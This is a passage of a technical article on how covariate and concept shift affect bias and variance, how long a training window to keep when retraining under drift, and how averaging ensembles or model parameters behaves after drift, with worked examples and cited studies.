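Ramé and colleagues average this variance over the test inputs and rewrite it using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two samples that compares similarities within each sample with similarities across them. For a fixed set of test inputs, the variance grows as the training inputs move further away by this measure. The formula doesn't include the outputs, so a change in the relation between inputs and outputs doesn't affect its value.

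Some of the assumptions are strong. One is that training inputs barely resemble one another, which is plausible for varied photographs but not for a forecaster's look-back windows, since consecutive windows may share all but one value. Ramé and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix. They also hold the training set fixed, so their variance leaves out the differences between models trained on different samples. Finally, they assume almost no bias on the training inputs, which excludes any model too simple for its task.

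The propositions also don't quite support the rule that covariate shift adds to variance rather than bias. New kinds of input are a form of covariate shift, and they add to the bias through the support-mismatch sum. Suppose a demand model's training data includes no days above 40 degrees. On the first such day, predictions from different training runs may differ, which is variance, but their average may also be far from the true demand, which is bias.

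*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that when test inputs fall outside the training range, the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined and cannot be estimated from data. The paper proposes a replacement that remains well defined.

### How covariate shift raises bias

Bias can increase even when the true relation stays the same, if the model is too simple to represent it. Suppose 100 training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the noise variance is 1 and the model is a straight line. The test inputs then move to the range from 1 to 2. The table compares a linear true relation, y = x, with a curved one, y = x².

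| True relation | Squared bias, old inputs | Squared bias, new inputs | Variance, old inputs | Variance, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| y = x² | 0.006 | 1.34 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The best straight line for the curve between 0 and 1 is x − 1/6, which fits well in that range but poorly beyond it. Variance makes up nearly four-fifths of the error not due to noise on the old inputs, while bias makes up nine-tenths of it on the new ones. Collecting 10,000 examples from the old range would reduce the variance on the new inputs to about 0.001 but leave the bias at 1.34.

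Bias can also rise without extrapolation. The line misses the curve by 1/6 at both ends of the old range, so if the new inputs all lie very close to 0 or 1, the squared bias is about 0.028, five times its old value.

A penalty has a similar effect even when the model has the right form. For example, two features might both have true coefficients of 1, with variances of 1 and 0.1 in training. With unlimited data, ridge regression with λ = 0.1 gives them fitted coefficients of 0.91 and 0.5. The squared bias is 1 × 0.09² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.033, which is small because the feature with the badly estimated coefficient hardly varies. If the two variances swap after training, the squared bias becomes 0.1 × 0.09² + 1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.25, about seven and a half times as much. The relation between the features and the target is unchanged, as is the total variance of the inputs, and with unlimited data there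 is no variance between training runs.

*TRACE* (2026) works through another case, in which the average input shifts but the true relation stays the same. The shift interacts with the penalty, so ridge regression would learn different coefficients from unlimited new data than from unlimited old data. A penalised model's coefficients therefore depend partly on the distribution of its training inputs.

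Tripuraneni and colleagues generalise the example of the swapped variances. They study random feature regression, in which a network's first layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the final layer. They call one shift harder than another if it puts relatively more of the test variance in directions where the training inputs varied little, without reducing the overall variance.

In this model of pure covariate shift, if the overall variance is the same in training and testing, a harder shift never lowers the bias. It never lowers the total error either, provided that the noise in the training labels is below a certain level. The variance term can rise or fall as the shift gets harder.

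Importance weighting, a common response to covariate shift, gives more weight to training records whose inputs have become more common. In *High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) analyse it for kernel ridge regression, a version of ridge regression that predicts from similarities between inputs. They find that weighting can reduce variance. With a suitable penalty, bias can also approach zero as the data grow, but with a penalty close to zero, their upper bound on the bias includes a term from the shift that doesn't shrink.

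Weighting also loses its effect as the penalty approaches zero, because a model that passes through every training point has no training errors to weight. This limits how much reweighting can help very flexible networks that fit their training data perfectly.

### Model size

In random feature regression, larger models can be less fragile on unfamiliar inputs, contrary to the classical worry that their high variance makes them more fragile. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that adding random features never raises the bias if the overall variance of the inputs stays the same. Once the features outnumber the training examples, and without a regularization penalty, adding more never raises the variance either, nor does it widen the gap in error between a harder and an easier shift.

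In this range, as the model grows, its error on shifted data is a linear function of its error on unshifted data. For a hard shift the slope is at least 1, so any improvement on unshifted data comes with an equal or larger improvement on shifted data. The paper cites a similar finding about image classifiers, in which each extra percentage point of accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images tends to come with 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1, a test set with a naturally occurring shift.

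In the limit of very many random features, the penalty is also easier to choose, because the best penalty is the same for the old and new inputs if their overall variance is equal. Under a hard shift, smaller models may need a much heavier penalty than the best one for the old data.

These results assume Gaussian inputs and a fixed relation that is effectively linear, so they do not apply to concept shift. In the ridge formula, recovering more of the old relation raises the error whenever κ cos θ is below 1/2, so a larger model could do worse because it had learned the old data better.

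### Measured bias and variance on shifted data

Yang and colleagues measured bias and variance on shifted images in 2020. They trained ResNet34, a standard network design, in a range of widths on random halves of CIFAR-10, using squared error. They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, to the test images.

Both bias and variance were higher on the corrupted images than on the originals. Bias was the larger term and accounted for most of the increase in error. The paper plots these results against network width but does not report what percentage of the increase came from each term.

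A blurred photograph of a cat still has the label "cat", so this is mainly covariate shift, and the simple rule predicts a rise mostly in variance. But the networks had never trained on images with these corruptions, so the rise in bias could come from support mismatch, which is consistent with the bias proposition of Ramé and colleagues.

Part of the apparent bias could be noise, because Yang and colleagues' measure of bias includes noise and a heavily blurred image may be ambiguous to anyone. However, networks trained on the full collection instead of half of it would probably have less variance, so bias might make up an even larger share of their error.

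Yang and colleagues also compared networks of different depths. Deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance on both the original and the corrupted images. Because bias was the larger term, they suggest that greater depth may help with shifted data. Bias changed in the same direction as in the random-feature results, but variance did not, although those results concern width rather than depth.

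More recent experiments show that bias can dominate when networks extrapolate. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), an ensemble of networks learned a function that depends only on a point's distance from the centre. At distances outside the training range, the ensemble's error was 2.42, and the disagreement between its members was 0.09 times that. The networks used ReLU units, which produce functions made of straight pieces. Beyond the training data, every member continued in a straight line in roughly the same direction. If disagreement and error are in the same units, variance accounted for about 1 per cent of the squared error.

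The paper also tested networks that compute the distance exactly and learn only how the output depends on it. Their error stayed at about 0.05 at unfamiliar angles but was 4.88 at unfamiliar distances, worse than that of the ordinary networks. Building in the distance calculation kept the error low under one covariate shift but not the other, so the effect of a shift depends on what the model has to extrapolate.

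Chemists had met the same problem earlier. *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles* (2021) examines networks that predict the energy of a system of atoms. The networks were trained only on distances between 0.35 and 0.45 nanometres, and outside that range the members of an ensemble made very similar errors. The paper attributes this to shared bias. Combining networks with different architectures made the members disagree more and lowered the bias, because different architectures extrapolate differently.

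But networks' predictions don't always agree when they extrapolate. *Extrapolating from neural network models* (2020) describes a network trained on the output of nuclear-physics models and saved at 100 points late in its training. The saved versions gave almost identical predictions for isotopes within the training range. Beyond it, the spread of their predictions soon far exceeded the network's typical error. Separately trained networks would probably have differed even more, since these versions all came from one training run.

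Variance can also identify the inputs on which a model does badly. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to produce many predictions for each case. In data on pairs of twins, with a covariate shift created by biased sampling, the variance from the part of the network that builds features rose for unusual cases. Its rank correlation with the error was 0.89, so variance and error tended to be high for the same people. Bias may have been high for them too, so the correlation doesn't show that variance made up most of the error.

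This limits what disagreement between models can reveal about drift. *Position* (2025) argues that common methods of estimating model uncertainty miss bias and capture only part of the variance. It recommends treating their estimates as lower bounds and checking bias separately on held-out data. Under drift, the held-out data would have to come from the new period.

Another common measurement, the variation in scores between runs, is easy to mistake for variance. Two runs can have the same score and still make different predictions. If each is wrong on 10 per cent of cases in a yes-or-no task and they share no errors, they have the same accuracy but disagree on 20 per cent of cases. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) repeated its experiments with different random seeds for five models on three datasets and found minimal variation in performance, but that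 doesn't show that the runs made similar predictions. Changing the seed also leaves out the variance between training sets.

Variation in scores between runs shows whether runs tend to go wrong on many inputs at once. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates that the true error rates of standard training runs on CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 percentage points. A run that misclassifies one image is hardly more likely to misclassify another, so the differences between runs cancel over many images. On shifted test data, the error rates differed more because the differences no longer cancelled, which suggests that each run had its own systematic way of handling the unfamiliar images.

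Ensemble results give indirect evidence about the size of the variance between seeds. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), five networks predicted a number for each node of a large graph. The R² of their combined predictions fell from 0.599 on ordinary nodes to 0.360 on nodes from differently connected parts of the graph. Averaging five independent runs removes four-fifths of the variance between seeds, so that variance is unlikely to explain most of the fall. The rest could come from bias, variance between training sets or noisier outputs. R² also depends on how widely the outputs vary among the nodes tested.

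Most of these studies use shifts that the researchers constructed, whereas financial data change on their own. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* (2026) splits R² on later data into three parts: how well forecasts line up with outcomes, a penalty for forecasts that are too large, and a penalty for variation between repeated runs. When complex models did worse than simple ones on large financial datasets, the cause was a surge in excessively large forecasts.

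This split has a separate term for variation between runs, so the penalty for forecasts that are too large presumably applies to the average forecast and is part of the bias. The ridge example with κ = 0.3 shows how drift can produce this penalty. With unlimited old data, the model's forecasts don't vary between runs and are perfectly correlated with the new expected outputs, but they are more than three times too large, which accounts for the entire error of 0.49.

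## How much old data to keep when retraining

Retraining on newer records is the usual remedy for drift, but the maintainer must decide how far back the training data should go. Including older records lowers variance, because a larger sample makes the model less sensitive to which records happen to be in it, but raises bias by pulling the model towards a relation that no longer holds. The best compromise depends on how the data drift, how complex the model is and how often the maintainer can retrain it.

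### A mean that keeps moving

Suppose there are no inputs, and each output is a mean plus independent noise with variance s². The mean rises by d at every step, and the forecast for the next output is the average of the last W values. The newest of those values has a mean d below the next one and the oldest has a mean Wd below it, so the forecast is too low by d(W + 1)/2 on average. Averaging W values reduces the variance of the noise to s²/W. Therefore

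expected error beyond noise = d²(W + 1)²/4 + s²/W.

With s = 1 and d = 0.01, this gives:

| Window W | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| 27 | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.010 | 0.27 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives W²(W + 1) = 2s²/d², so the best W is about the cube root of 2s²/d², which is 27 here. If the mean moves eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to 6 or 7 values and the error rises to about 0.25. Under steady drift, a window that is far too long increases the error more than one that is far too short. A window of 108, four times the best length, has an error of 0.31, while a window of 7, about a quarter of the best length, has an error of 0.14.

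Some learners use decay instead of a window, multiplying the weight of every old record by a factor q at each step. For this moving mean, decay has the same bias and variance as a window of (1 + q)/(1 − q) values.

The best window depends on the direction of the drift as well as its speed. If each step of 0.01 goes up or down at random, the steps partly cancel. The squared bias, averaged over possible paths, is then only about d²W/3, and the best window is about 173 values.

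Keeping some records from before a sudden jump can reduce error, as Pesaran and Timmermann showed for forecasting models in 2007. If the mean jumped by c n steps ago and the noise has standard deviation s, older values make up a share s²/(2c²n) of the best window, provided that this is below 1. With s = 1 and a jump of 0.3 ten steps ago, more than half of the best window predates the jump. Its error is 0.072, against 0.100 for the ten newer values alone. For a jump of 1, the share is only 5 per cent, so nearly all the older data should be discarded.

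The cube root also appears in the general theory of learning under drift, summarised in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023). Suppose the distribution changes by at most Δ per step, and the learner chooses from a family of classifiers with VC dimension ν, a measure of the family's flexibility. If the learner trains on the last r records, the error from limited data is of order √(ν/r) and the error from drift is of order rΔ. The best r is of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), which gives an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3). A family with eight times the VC dimension therefore needs a window about twice as long. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives the same dependence on Δ for classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary when some labels are wrong.

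### Drift rate and model complexity

If complex models need longer windows, fast drift should favour simple ones. In *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018) tested this idea as two hypotheses: that faster drift calls for faster forgetting, and that faster forgetting calls for a learner with less variance.

The experiments used three related classifiers. Naive Bayes treats the inputs as independent once the class is known, which gives it high bias and low variance. A1DE lets each input also depend on one other input, and A2DE lets it depend on two. Each added dependence lowers bias and raises variance.

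The artificial streams contained 5,000 records with 200 yes-or-no inputs, half of them irrelevant to the class. Every ten steps, the probabilities of a random half of the inputs allowed to drift shifted by 0.05 (fast drift), 0.01 (medium) or 0.0005 (slow). Each classifier predicted every record's class before learning from that record. The table gives each classifier's error rate with the best of three window sizes (20, 50 and 500 records).

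| Drift | Naive Bayes | A1DE | A2DE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.253 | 0.337 | 0.361 |
| Medium | 0.0531 | 0.047 | 0.083 |
| Slow | 0.0289 | 0.0156 | 0.0151 |

As the hypotheses predict, the best classifier changes from the simplest to the most complex when drift slows. However, A2DE's lead over A1DE under slow drift is tiny. Zaidi and colleagues did not measure bias and variance separately, so the explanation relies on what is known about the three classifiers.

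One result went against the first hypothesis. Under fast drift, naive Bayes did best with the shortest window, but A1DE and A2DE did best with slower forgetting. Zaidi and colleagues trace this to the class and two of the inputs, whose probabilities never drifted. A long window gave the complex classifiers good estimates of these stable probabilities. No window gave them good estimates of the drifting ones, because short windows held too few records and long ones held outdated records. Their error therefore depended mostly on how well they had estimated the stable probabilities. This suggests using different windows for different inputs, a need that can't be seen from a single overall drift rate.

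The coarse choice of window sizes also limits the experiment. Replacing the window with decay reduced the error of naive Bayes under fast drift from 0.253 to 0.186. For a steadily moving mean, the decay rate used, 0.15, is equivalent to a window of about 13 records, so even 20 may have been too many.

*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about share prices. It compares two models that predicted the returns of 17 American industries, a linear model trained on the last 64 months and a random forest trained on all available history. In each of the three recessions between 1990 and 2016, the linear model did better in more than half of the industries.

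Their theory bounds a model's error by the sum of three terms: the error of the best model in its class, the error from limited data and the error from outdated data. In one example, the true relation is a line whose slope changes by η per period, plus a fixed wave of size γ that no straight line can fit. The window that minimises the bound is of order η^(−1/2) for a linear model and η^(−3/5) for a flexible kernel model. Ignoring constants, if η is 0.00001, those windows are 316 and 1,000 periods. The error bounds are then γ² + 0.003 for the linear model and 0.01 for the kernel model, so the linear model has the lower bound unless γ² exceeds about 0.007.

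These lengths come from a worst-case bound in which the error from drift grows in proportion to the window length. If the slope keeps moving in one direction, the linear model's squared bias grows with the square of the window length, as it does for the moving mean. For small η, the model's best window is then longer than the one derived from the bound.

### Windows that adapt to the data

All these formulas need the drift rate, which a maintainer rarely knows. Estimating it is hard because there may be only one record from today's distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal avoid the problem by comparing windows with each other:

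1. Start with the most recent record.
2. Compare the last r records with the last 2r. For a family of models, this means finding the model whose average loss differs most between the two windows.
3. If the difference is small enough to be chance, double r and repeat. Otherwise, stop and train on the last r records.

This works because doubling the window reduces the error from limited data by a known factor, while the extra error from drift is at most the distance between the two windows' underlying distributions. In the moving-mean example, the averages of the last 32 and the last 64 values differ by 0.16 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.125. For the last 64 and the last 128, the figures are 0.32 and 0.088. A rule that stops doubling the window when the difference reaches two standard deviations would most often give a window of 64, with an error of 0.12, about twice the best possible.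 Without drift, the same rule would usually give much longer windows.

Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, their method's error bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, apart from a very slowly growing term. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. If the distribution moves back and forth without going far, their method can use much more data than one that assumes every step leads further away. The main difficulty is computing the comparison in step 2, which is infeasible for many families of models. Using the method also requires knowing in advance how quickly the error from limited data shrinks. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) removes that requirement for discrete distributions by calculating the bound from the data.

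A more practical test is to compare fitted models. In *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Huang and Wang (2023) choose the longest window whose model does not do significantly worse on recent data than models trained on shorter windows. They tested this method on nurse staffing, using data on emergency visits in New York City. Relying on data more than six months old cost twice as much as using only the previous week, and their method cut costs by 3 to 64 per cent compared with various alternatives.

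The test needs a threshold for "significantly worse". Huang and Wang use a formula with constants that the user sets, while Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, estimate the threshold by repeatedly resampling the data in the shorter window. In one of their simulations, the mean loss jumped from 1 to 2 halfway through 2,000 steps. The task was to forecast the level that 95 per cent of losses stay below. Subtracting the reported variance from the mean squared error gives the squared bias:

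| Window | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0235 | 0.0047 | 0.0282 |
| 500 | 0.0476 | 0.0025 | 0.0501 |
| 750 | 0.0692 | 0.0018 | 0.0710 |
| All past data | 0.1241 | 0.0013 | 0.1254 |
| Adaptive, resampled threshold | 0.0136 | 0.0055 | 0.0191 |

Among the fixed windows, squared bias grows almost in proportion to length, and variance shrinks almost in inverse proportion. This pattern suggests that a fixed window of about 110 would have an error of roughly 0.021, so much of the adaptive method's advantage may arise because the comparison didn't include a shorter fixed window. But nobody would know to choose 110 without knowing about the jump.

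The choice of threshold greatly affects the error. Huang and Wang's method, with constants from their paper, had an error of 0.0722 in this simulation, worse than the two shorter fixed windows. When the mean followed a slow wave, the method's error was 1.09, compared with 0.086 for a fixed window of 250 and 0.034 for the resampled threshold. When the mean wandered at random, a fixed window of 250 did as well as the resampled threshold or slightly better.

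Li and colleagues' method had the lowest average forecast loss on daily S&P 500 losses from the end of 2006 to October 2025. Its average forecast loss was about 4 per cent below that of a 250-day window. Huang and Wang's method did better during the 2008 crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, and a fixed 750-day window did slightly better during the 2025 tariff episode.

Validation data pose the same problem, since old records may favour a model that suited the past. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) found that the best validation window was long for stable data, medium for a collection of scientific papers and short for house sales in Dubai. Capponi and colleagues build on its method to choose the model class and training window together. They compare candidates in pairs, so that shocks affecting both models largely cancel, and pick a separate validation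 window for each pair.

Their procedure achieved an R² of 0.049 on the industry returns, measured against a forecast of zero, which was 14 per cent higher than the R² of the best fixed validation window. In the 1990 recession its R² was 0.027, against 0.009 for the shortest fixed window, but in 2001 and 2008 it was only slightly higher than that of the best long window.

### A limited retraining budget

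So far the forecast has used a fresh average at every step. If the maintainer can retrain only once every R steps, the model also ages between retrainings, and the condition for the best window in the moving-mean example becomes

W²(W + R) = 2s²/d².

With R = 50, the best window falls from 27 values to 17, and the average error rises from 0.057 to 0.19. The window shrinks because ageing adds to the lag that the old data already cause, and squaring the total makes each further bit of lag add more to the error. If the mean moves up or down at random, later steps are unrelated to earlier ones, so ageing raises the error but leaves the best window unchanged.

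Sometimes retraining costs more than it saves. In *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), Regol, Schwinn and colleagues define α as the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If consecutive models never differ by more than L in expected loss on the same data, the best schedule over T periods contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With T = 8, α = 0.9 and L = 0.01, the bound is negative, so the maintainer should keep the old model. A single retraining at the best moment would cost 0.9 and save at most 0.2, because a model four periods newer is at most 0.04 better in each of the five remaining periods.

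Regol and colleagues propose forecasting the accuracy of current and future models and retraining when the expected savings justify it, with an allowance for uncertainty. They tested this by predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. With α = 0.1, the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times on average and reached 83 per cent accuracy, while their method retrained 2.5 times on average. With α = 0.9, the best schedule never retrained and had 66 per cent accuracy, while their method retrained 0.1 times on average. ADWIN, a common drift detector that compares older and newer parts of a stream, triggered retraining about once in both cases because it doesn't factor in cost.

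When the number of retrainings is fixed, one must also decide when to use them. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared three policies with budgets of 5, 10 and 20 retrainings: a regular schedule, a trigger that fires when the error passes a threshold, and ADWIN. The table shows the accuracy of a linear model on artificial streams after the drift began. The model was not updated between retrainings.

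| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retrain | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The error threshold often used up its budget on noise before the drift began, while ADWIN missed much of the gradual drift and left most of its budget unused. The 27 per cent error threshold may have been too low for frozen models, whose error after sudden drift averaged about 30 per cent even under the regular schedule. The two triggers' lead under recurring drift was not statistically reliable.

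Delays can also reduce the number of retrainings that take place. In Dasari's simulation, no retraining could start while another was in progress. When each one took 520 steps and one was scheduled every 500, every other retraining was skipped, so only about 10 of the 20 budgeted retrainings took place.

None of the policies made a practical difference when the model also updated itself after every record. On a set of loans, regular retraining did slightly worse than never retraining (0.702 against 0.715), because each full retraining used a small recent sample and discarded what the model had learned from older data. But Dasari's models received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, and a lender's model would not.

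*RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) limits average resource use instead of the number of retrainings by keeping a running total. Each update adds the resources it uses to the total, and each step subtracts the allowance, down to a minimum of zero. The model updates only if the estimated benefit, based on past losses, exceeds a threshold that rises with the total. If an update uses 1 unit and the allowance is 0.1 per step, one update leaves a total of 0.9, which takes nine steps to return to zero. Each update uses only the newest data, so Piaseczny and colleagues recommend the method for drift that does not recur. If old patterns return, discarding old records or replacing the oldest members of an ensemble can remove information that would be useful in the next period.

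## What averaging several models does under drift

Another common response to drift is to combine several models into an ensemble. In the simplest kind, all the models learn from the same past data and their predictions have fixed, equal weights. This averaging reduces variance but not bias, so its value depends on whether the drift has raised variance or bias. Ensembles that reweight, add or drop models as new outcomes arrive can also reduce bias.

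### The variance of an average

Suppose M models each have variance v at some input, and any two of them have correlation r, so their covariance is rv. The variance of their sum is the total of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances. Averaging divides the sum by M, and therefore its variance by M²:

variance of the average = [Mv + M(M − 1)rv] / M² = v(1 + (M − 1)r) / M.

Averaging M models doesn't change the bias under squared loss if each model predicts f̄ on average over training runs, because their mean then also predicts f̄ on average.

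With v = 0.20, r = 0.3 and M = 10, the variance falls to 0.074. The table shows how averaging ten models changes the error beyond noise, before and after three kinds of drift.

| Case | Squared bias | Variance of one model | Correlation | Error, one model | Error, ten models | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.124 | 50% |
| Changed relation | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.574 | 18% |
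| New inputs, members differ | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.346 | 59% |
| New inputs, members agree | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.778 | 8% |

Averaging reduces the error by 0.126 both before the drift and after the relation changes. That is half of the original error, but less than a fifth of the error once the squared bias has reached 0.50. If unfamiliar inputs have quadrupled the variance instead, averaging removes most of the error, unless the models all extrapolate similarly.

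Adding more models can't reduce the variance below rv, which is 0.06 before the drift, and ten models already come close to that. If the members differ only in their random seeds, rv measures how much the prediction, averaged over seeds, varies between training sets. Neal and colleagues split the total variance into two parts, and this is one of them. Averaging can't remove the effects of a sample's peculiarities because every member has learned from that same sample.

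Averaging can still lower bias indirectly, because reducing the variance makes the best training window shorter. In the moving-mean example, with drift of 0.01 per step, the best window was 27 values and the error was 0.057. If a learner has the same bias and variance as that moving average, and averaging ten runs cuts its variance to 37 per cent of the original, the best window is 19 values. Squared bias falls from 0.020 to 0.010, and the total error is 0.030, compared with 0.033 if the window stays at 27.

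For log loss, Adlam and colleagues prove that averaging the log odds leaves the bias unchanged and doesn't increase the variance, whereas averaging the probabilities can raise or lower the bias. In the earlier example, a training run gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chance, and the central prediction is 0.75. Averaging the probabilities from two independent runs lowers the central prediction to about 0.73. The bias then falls from 0.144 to 0.114 if drift has taken the true probability to 0.5, but rises from 0.144 to 0.171 if drift has taken it to 0.95. The averaged probabilities are less extreme, which lowers the bias if outcomes have become harder to predict and raises it if they have become easier.

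### The ambiguity decomposition

The variance formula describes an average over all possible training runs. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived a related result for one particular set of trained models and a single outcome y. Give each member's prediction f_a a weight w_a, with no negative weights and a total of one, and let F be the weighted mean of the predictions. Each member's error is then

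y − f_a = (y − F) + (F − f_a).

Squaring both sides and taking the weighted mean over members produces a cross term, 2(y − F) times the weighted mean of (F − f_a). That mean is zero by the definition of F, so the cross term vanishes and

(y − F)² = weighted mean of (y − f_a)² − weighted mean of (f_a − F)².

The last term, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity, measures how much the members disagree. It can't be negative, so under squared loss the ensemble is never worse than its weighted average member. It can easily be worse than its best member, as in this example with equal weights:

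| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average member | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | – | 1.4 |
| Squared error if y = 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.267 | 0.16 |
| Squared error if y = 3 | 4 | 2.56 | 1.44 | 2.667 | 2.56 |

If drift moves the outcome from 1 to 3, the ambiguity stays at 0.107, but the ensemble's advantage over its average member shrinks from 40 per cent of that member's error to 4 per cent. The member that was best before the drift becomes the worst.

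*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) points out that the guarantee also holds for log loss, because log loss is convex. It doesn't hold for accuracy. In the earlier example of a label that changed, a majority vote was wrong every time, although 30 per cent of the individual models were right.

We can compute the ambiguity without outcomes, as we can the variance estimate from two halves of the data. The members' average squared error is always at least as large as the ambiguity, so strong disagreement reliably indicates large errors. But errors can also be large when disagreement is weak, since the three members above disagree by the same amount whether y is 1 or 3.

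Making the members disagree more helps only if it doesn't make each one much worse. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to approximate a square wave from 200 examples, withholding a different 40 examples from each network. The ensemble's error was about the same as when every network used all 200 examples, so the extra disagreement made up for the smaller training sets.

The withheld examples also gave an estimate of each network's error, and choosing the weights from those estimates clearly reduced the ensemble's error. But weights chosen this way can go out of date. In the table, weights chosen before the drift would favour the first member, which has the largest error afterwards.

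### Averaging parameters instead of predictions

An ensemble of 20 networks takes about 20 times as much computation to run as one network. Weight averaging avoids the extra computation by averaging the networks' parameters into a single network.

Averaging the parameters of several models can fail badly because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. For example, suppose a model predicts abx, where a and b are its parameters. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both predict x, but their average, (0, 0), always predicts zero. Averaging is much safer when the parameters are close together. The settings (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) both predict 0.99x, and their average, (1, 1), predicts x.

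The general argument expands each network's output around the averaged parameters. The first-order terms cancel, because the networks' deviations from their own average add up to zero. What remains is of the order of Δ², where Δ is the largest distance between any network's parameters and the average. Ramé and colleagues use this to write the expected error of the averaged network, for labels without noise, as

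squared bias + variance/M + (M − 1)/M × covariance + a locality term of order Δ².

The first three terms are the same as for averaged predictions. Using a single network adds the locality term. Networks that predict differently have a lower covariance, but their parameters also tend to be further apart, which increases the locality term.

Their method, DiWA, is meant to balance the two. Every run starts from the same pretrained network, and the runs differ moderately in settings such as the learning rate. With extreme settings, or with different starting values for the final layer, the averaged network could do worse than the individual networks.

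Ramé and colleagues tested DiWA in 2022 on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections. Each collection contains several domains, such as photographs, clip art and sketches, and the model has to classify images from a domain absent from its training data. The table gives the average accuracy when all runs began with the same final layer.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, the best of 20 on validation data | 65.6% |
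| Parameters averaged along one training run | 67.1% |
| Predictions of 20 networks averaged | 67.2% |
| Parameters of 20 networks averaged | 67.6% |
| Parameters of 60 networks averaged | 68.0% |

The last figure was a record for the benchmark at the time, 1.1 points above the previous best. But averaging 60 networks eliminated only about 7 per cent of the single network's mistakes, and a single training run was enough for more than half of the gain. These collections shift mainly in their inputs, which should favour averaging according to the two propositions about bias and variance.

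A further test compared averaging with retraining on labelled examples from the new domain. For art images in one of the collections, averaging 20 networks raised accuracy from 62.9 to 67.3 per cent. Retraining only the final layer of a single network on a fifth of the art images raised it to 68.0 per cent, and doing both gave 70.4 per cent.

Averaging made almost no difference on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label. In the hardest test, the relation between colour and label reverses, so a model that relies on colour alone is right only 10 per cent of the time. A single network scored 10.3 per cent, averaging the predictions of 20 networks gave 9.9 per cent, and averaging their parameters gave 10.6 per cent. All the networks had learned to use colour, so both averages used it too.

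IRM and Fishr, which are designed to handle a changed relation by finding relations common to all the training domains, also scored about 10 per cent when the researchers selected models on data from those domains. They reached almost 59 per cent only when the researchers used data from the reversed domain, which gave evidence of the change. With that selection, a single ordinary network reached 21.5 per cent, and the uniform average of 20 networks stayed at 10.6 per cent.

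### Ensembles that change as outcomes arrive

An ensemble can reduce the bias caused by a changed relation if some of its members are trained on new data. For example, the average of the ten old models in the second row of the first table has a squared bias of 0.50 and a variance of 0.074, which gives an error of 0.574. After the drift, the maintainer trains one more model on a few new records. The new model has no bias, but its variance is 0.60, so its error is slightly larger than the old average's.

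Giving the newcomer half of the total weight halves the bias, which divides its square by four. If the newcomer is independent of the old models, then

error = 0.50/4 + (0.074 + 0.60)/4 ≈ 0.29,

about half the error of either predictor alone. Without the drift, the same newcomer would have raised the error from 0.124 to 0.18. The right weight therefore depends on whether the relation has changed, and recent outcomes are the best evidence of that.

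Reweighting can also reduce bias without any new members, provided that the old ones disagree. If they all made the same prediction, changing the weights would not change the average. In the ambiguity example, moving all the weight to the third member after the drift lowers the squared error from 2.56 to 1.44.

Adaptive Random Forest, introduced in 2017, reweights its members and also replaces them. Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026), in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, describe how it handles each record in a stream:

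1. Every decision tree votes on the record's class, with more weight for trees that have been more accurate.
2. When the true class arrives, the algorithm draws a random number k for each tree from a Poisson distribution with mean 6, then trains the tree on k copies of the record. The trees therefore give different weights to the same record and grow differently.
3. At regular intervals, each leaf considers splitting on one of a random subset of the inputs. It splits if the best input's score exceeds the second best's by more than chance would explain.
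4. Two drift detectors monitor each tree. If the first gives a warning, the algorithm starts to train a new tree in the background.
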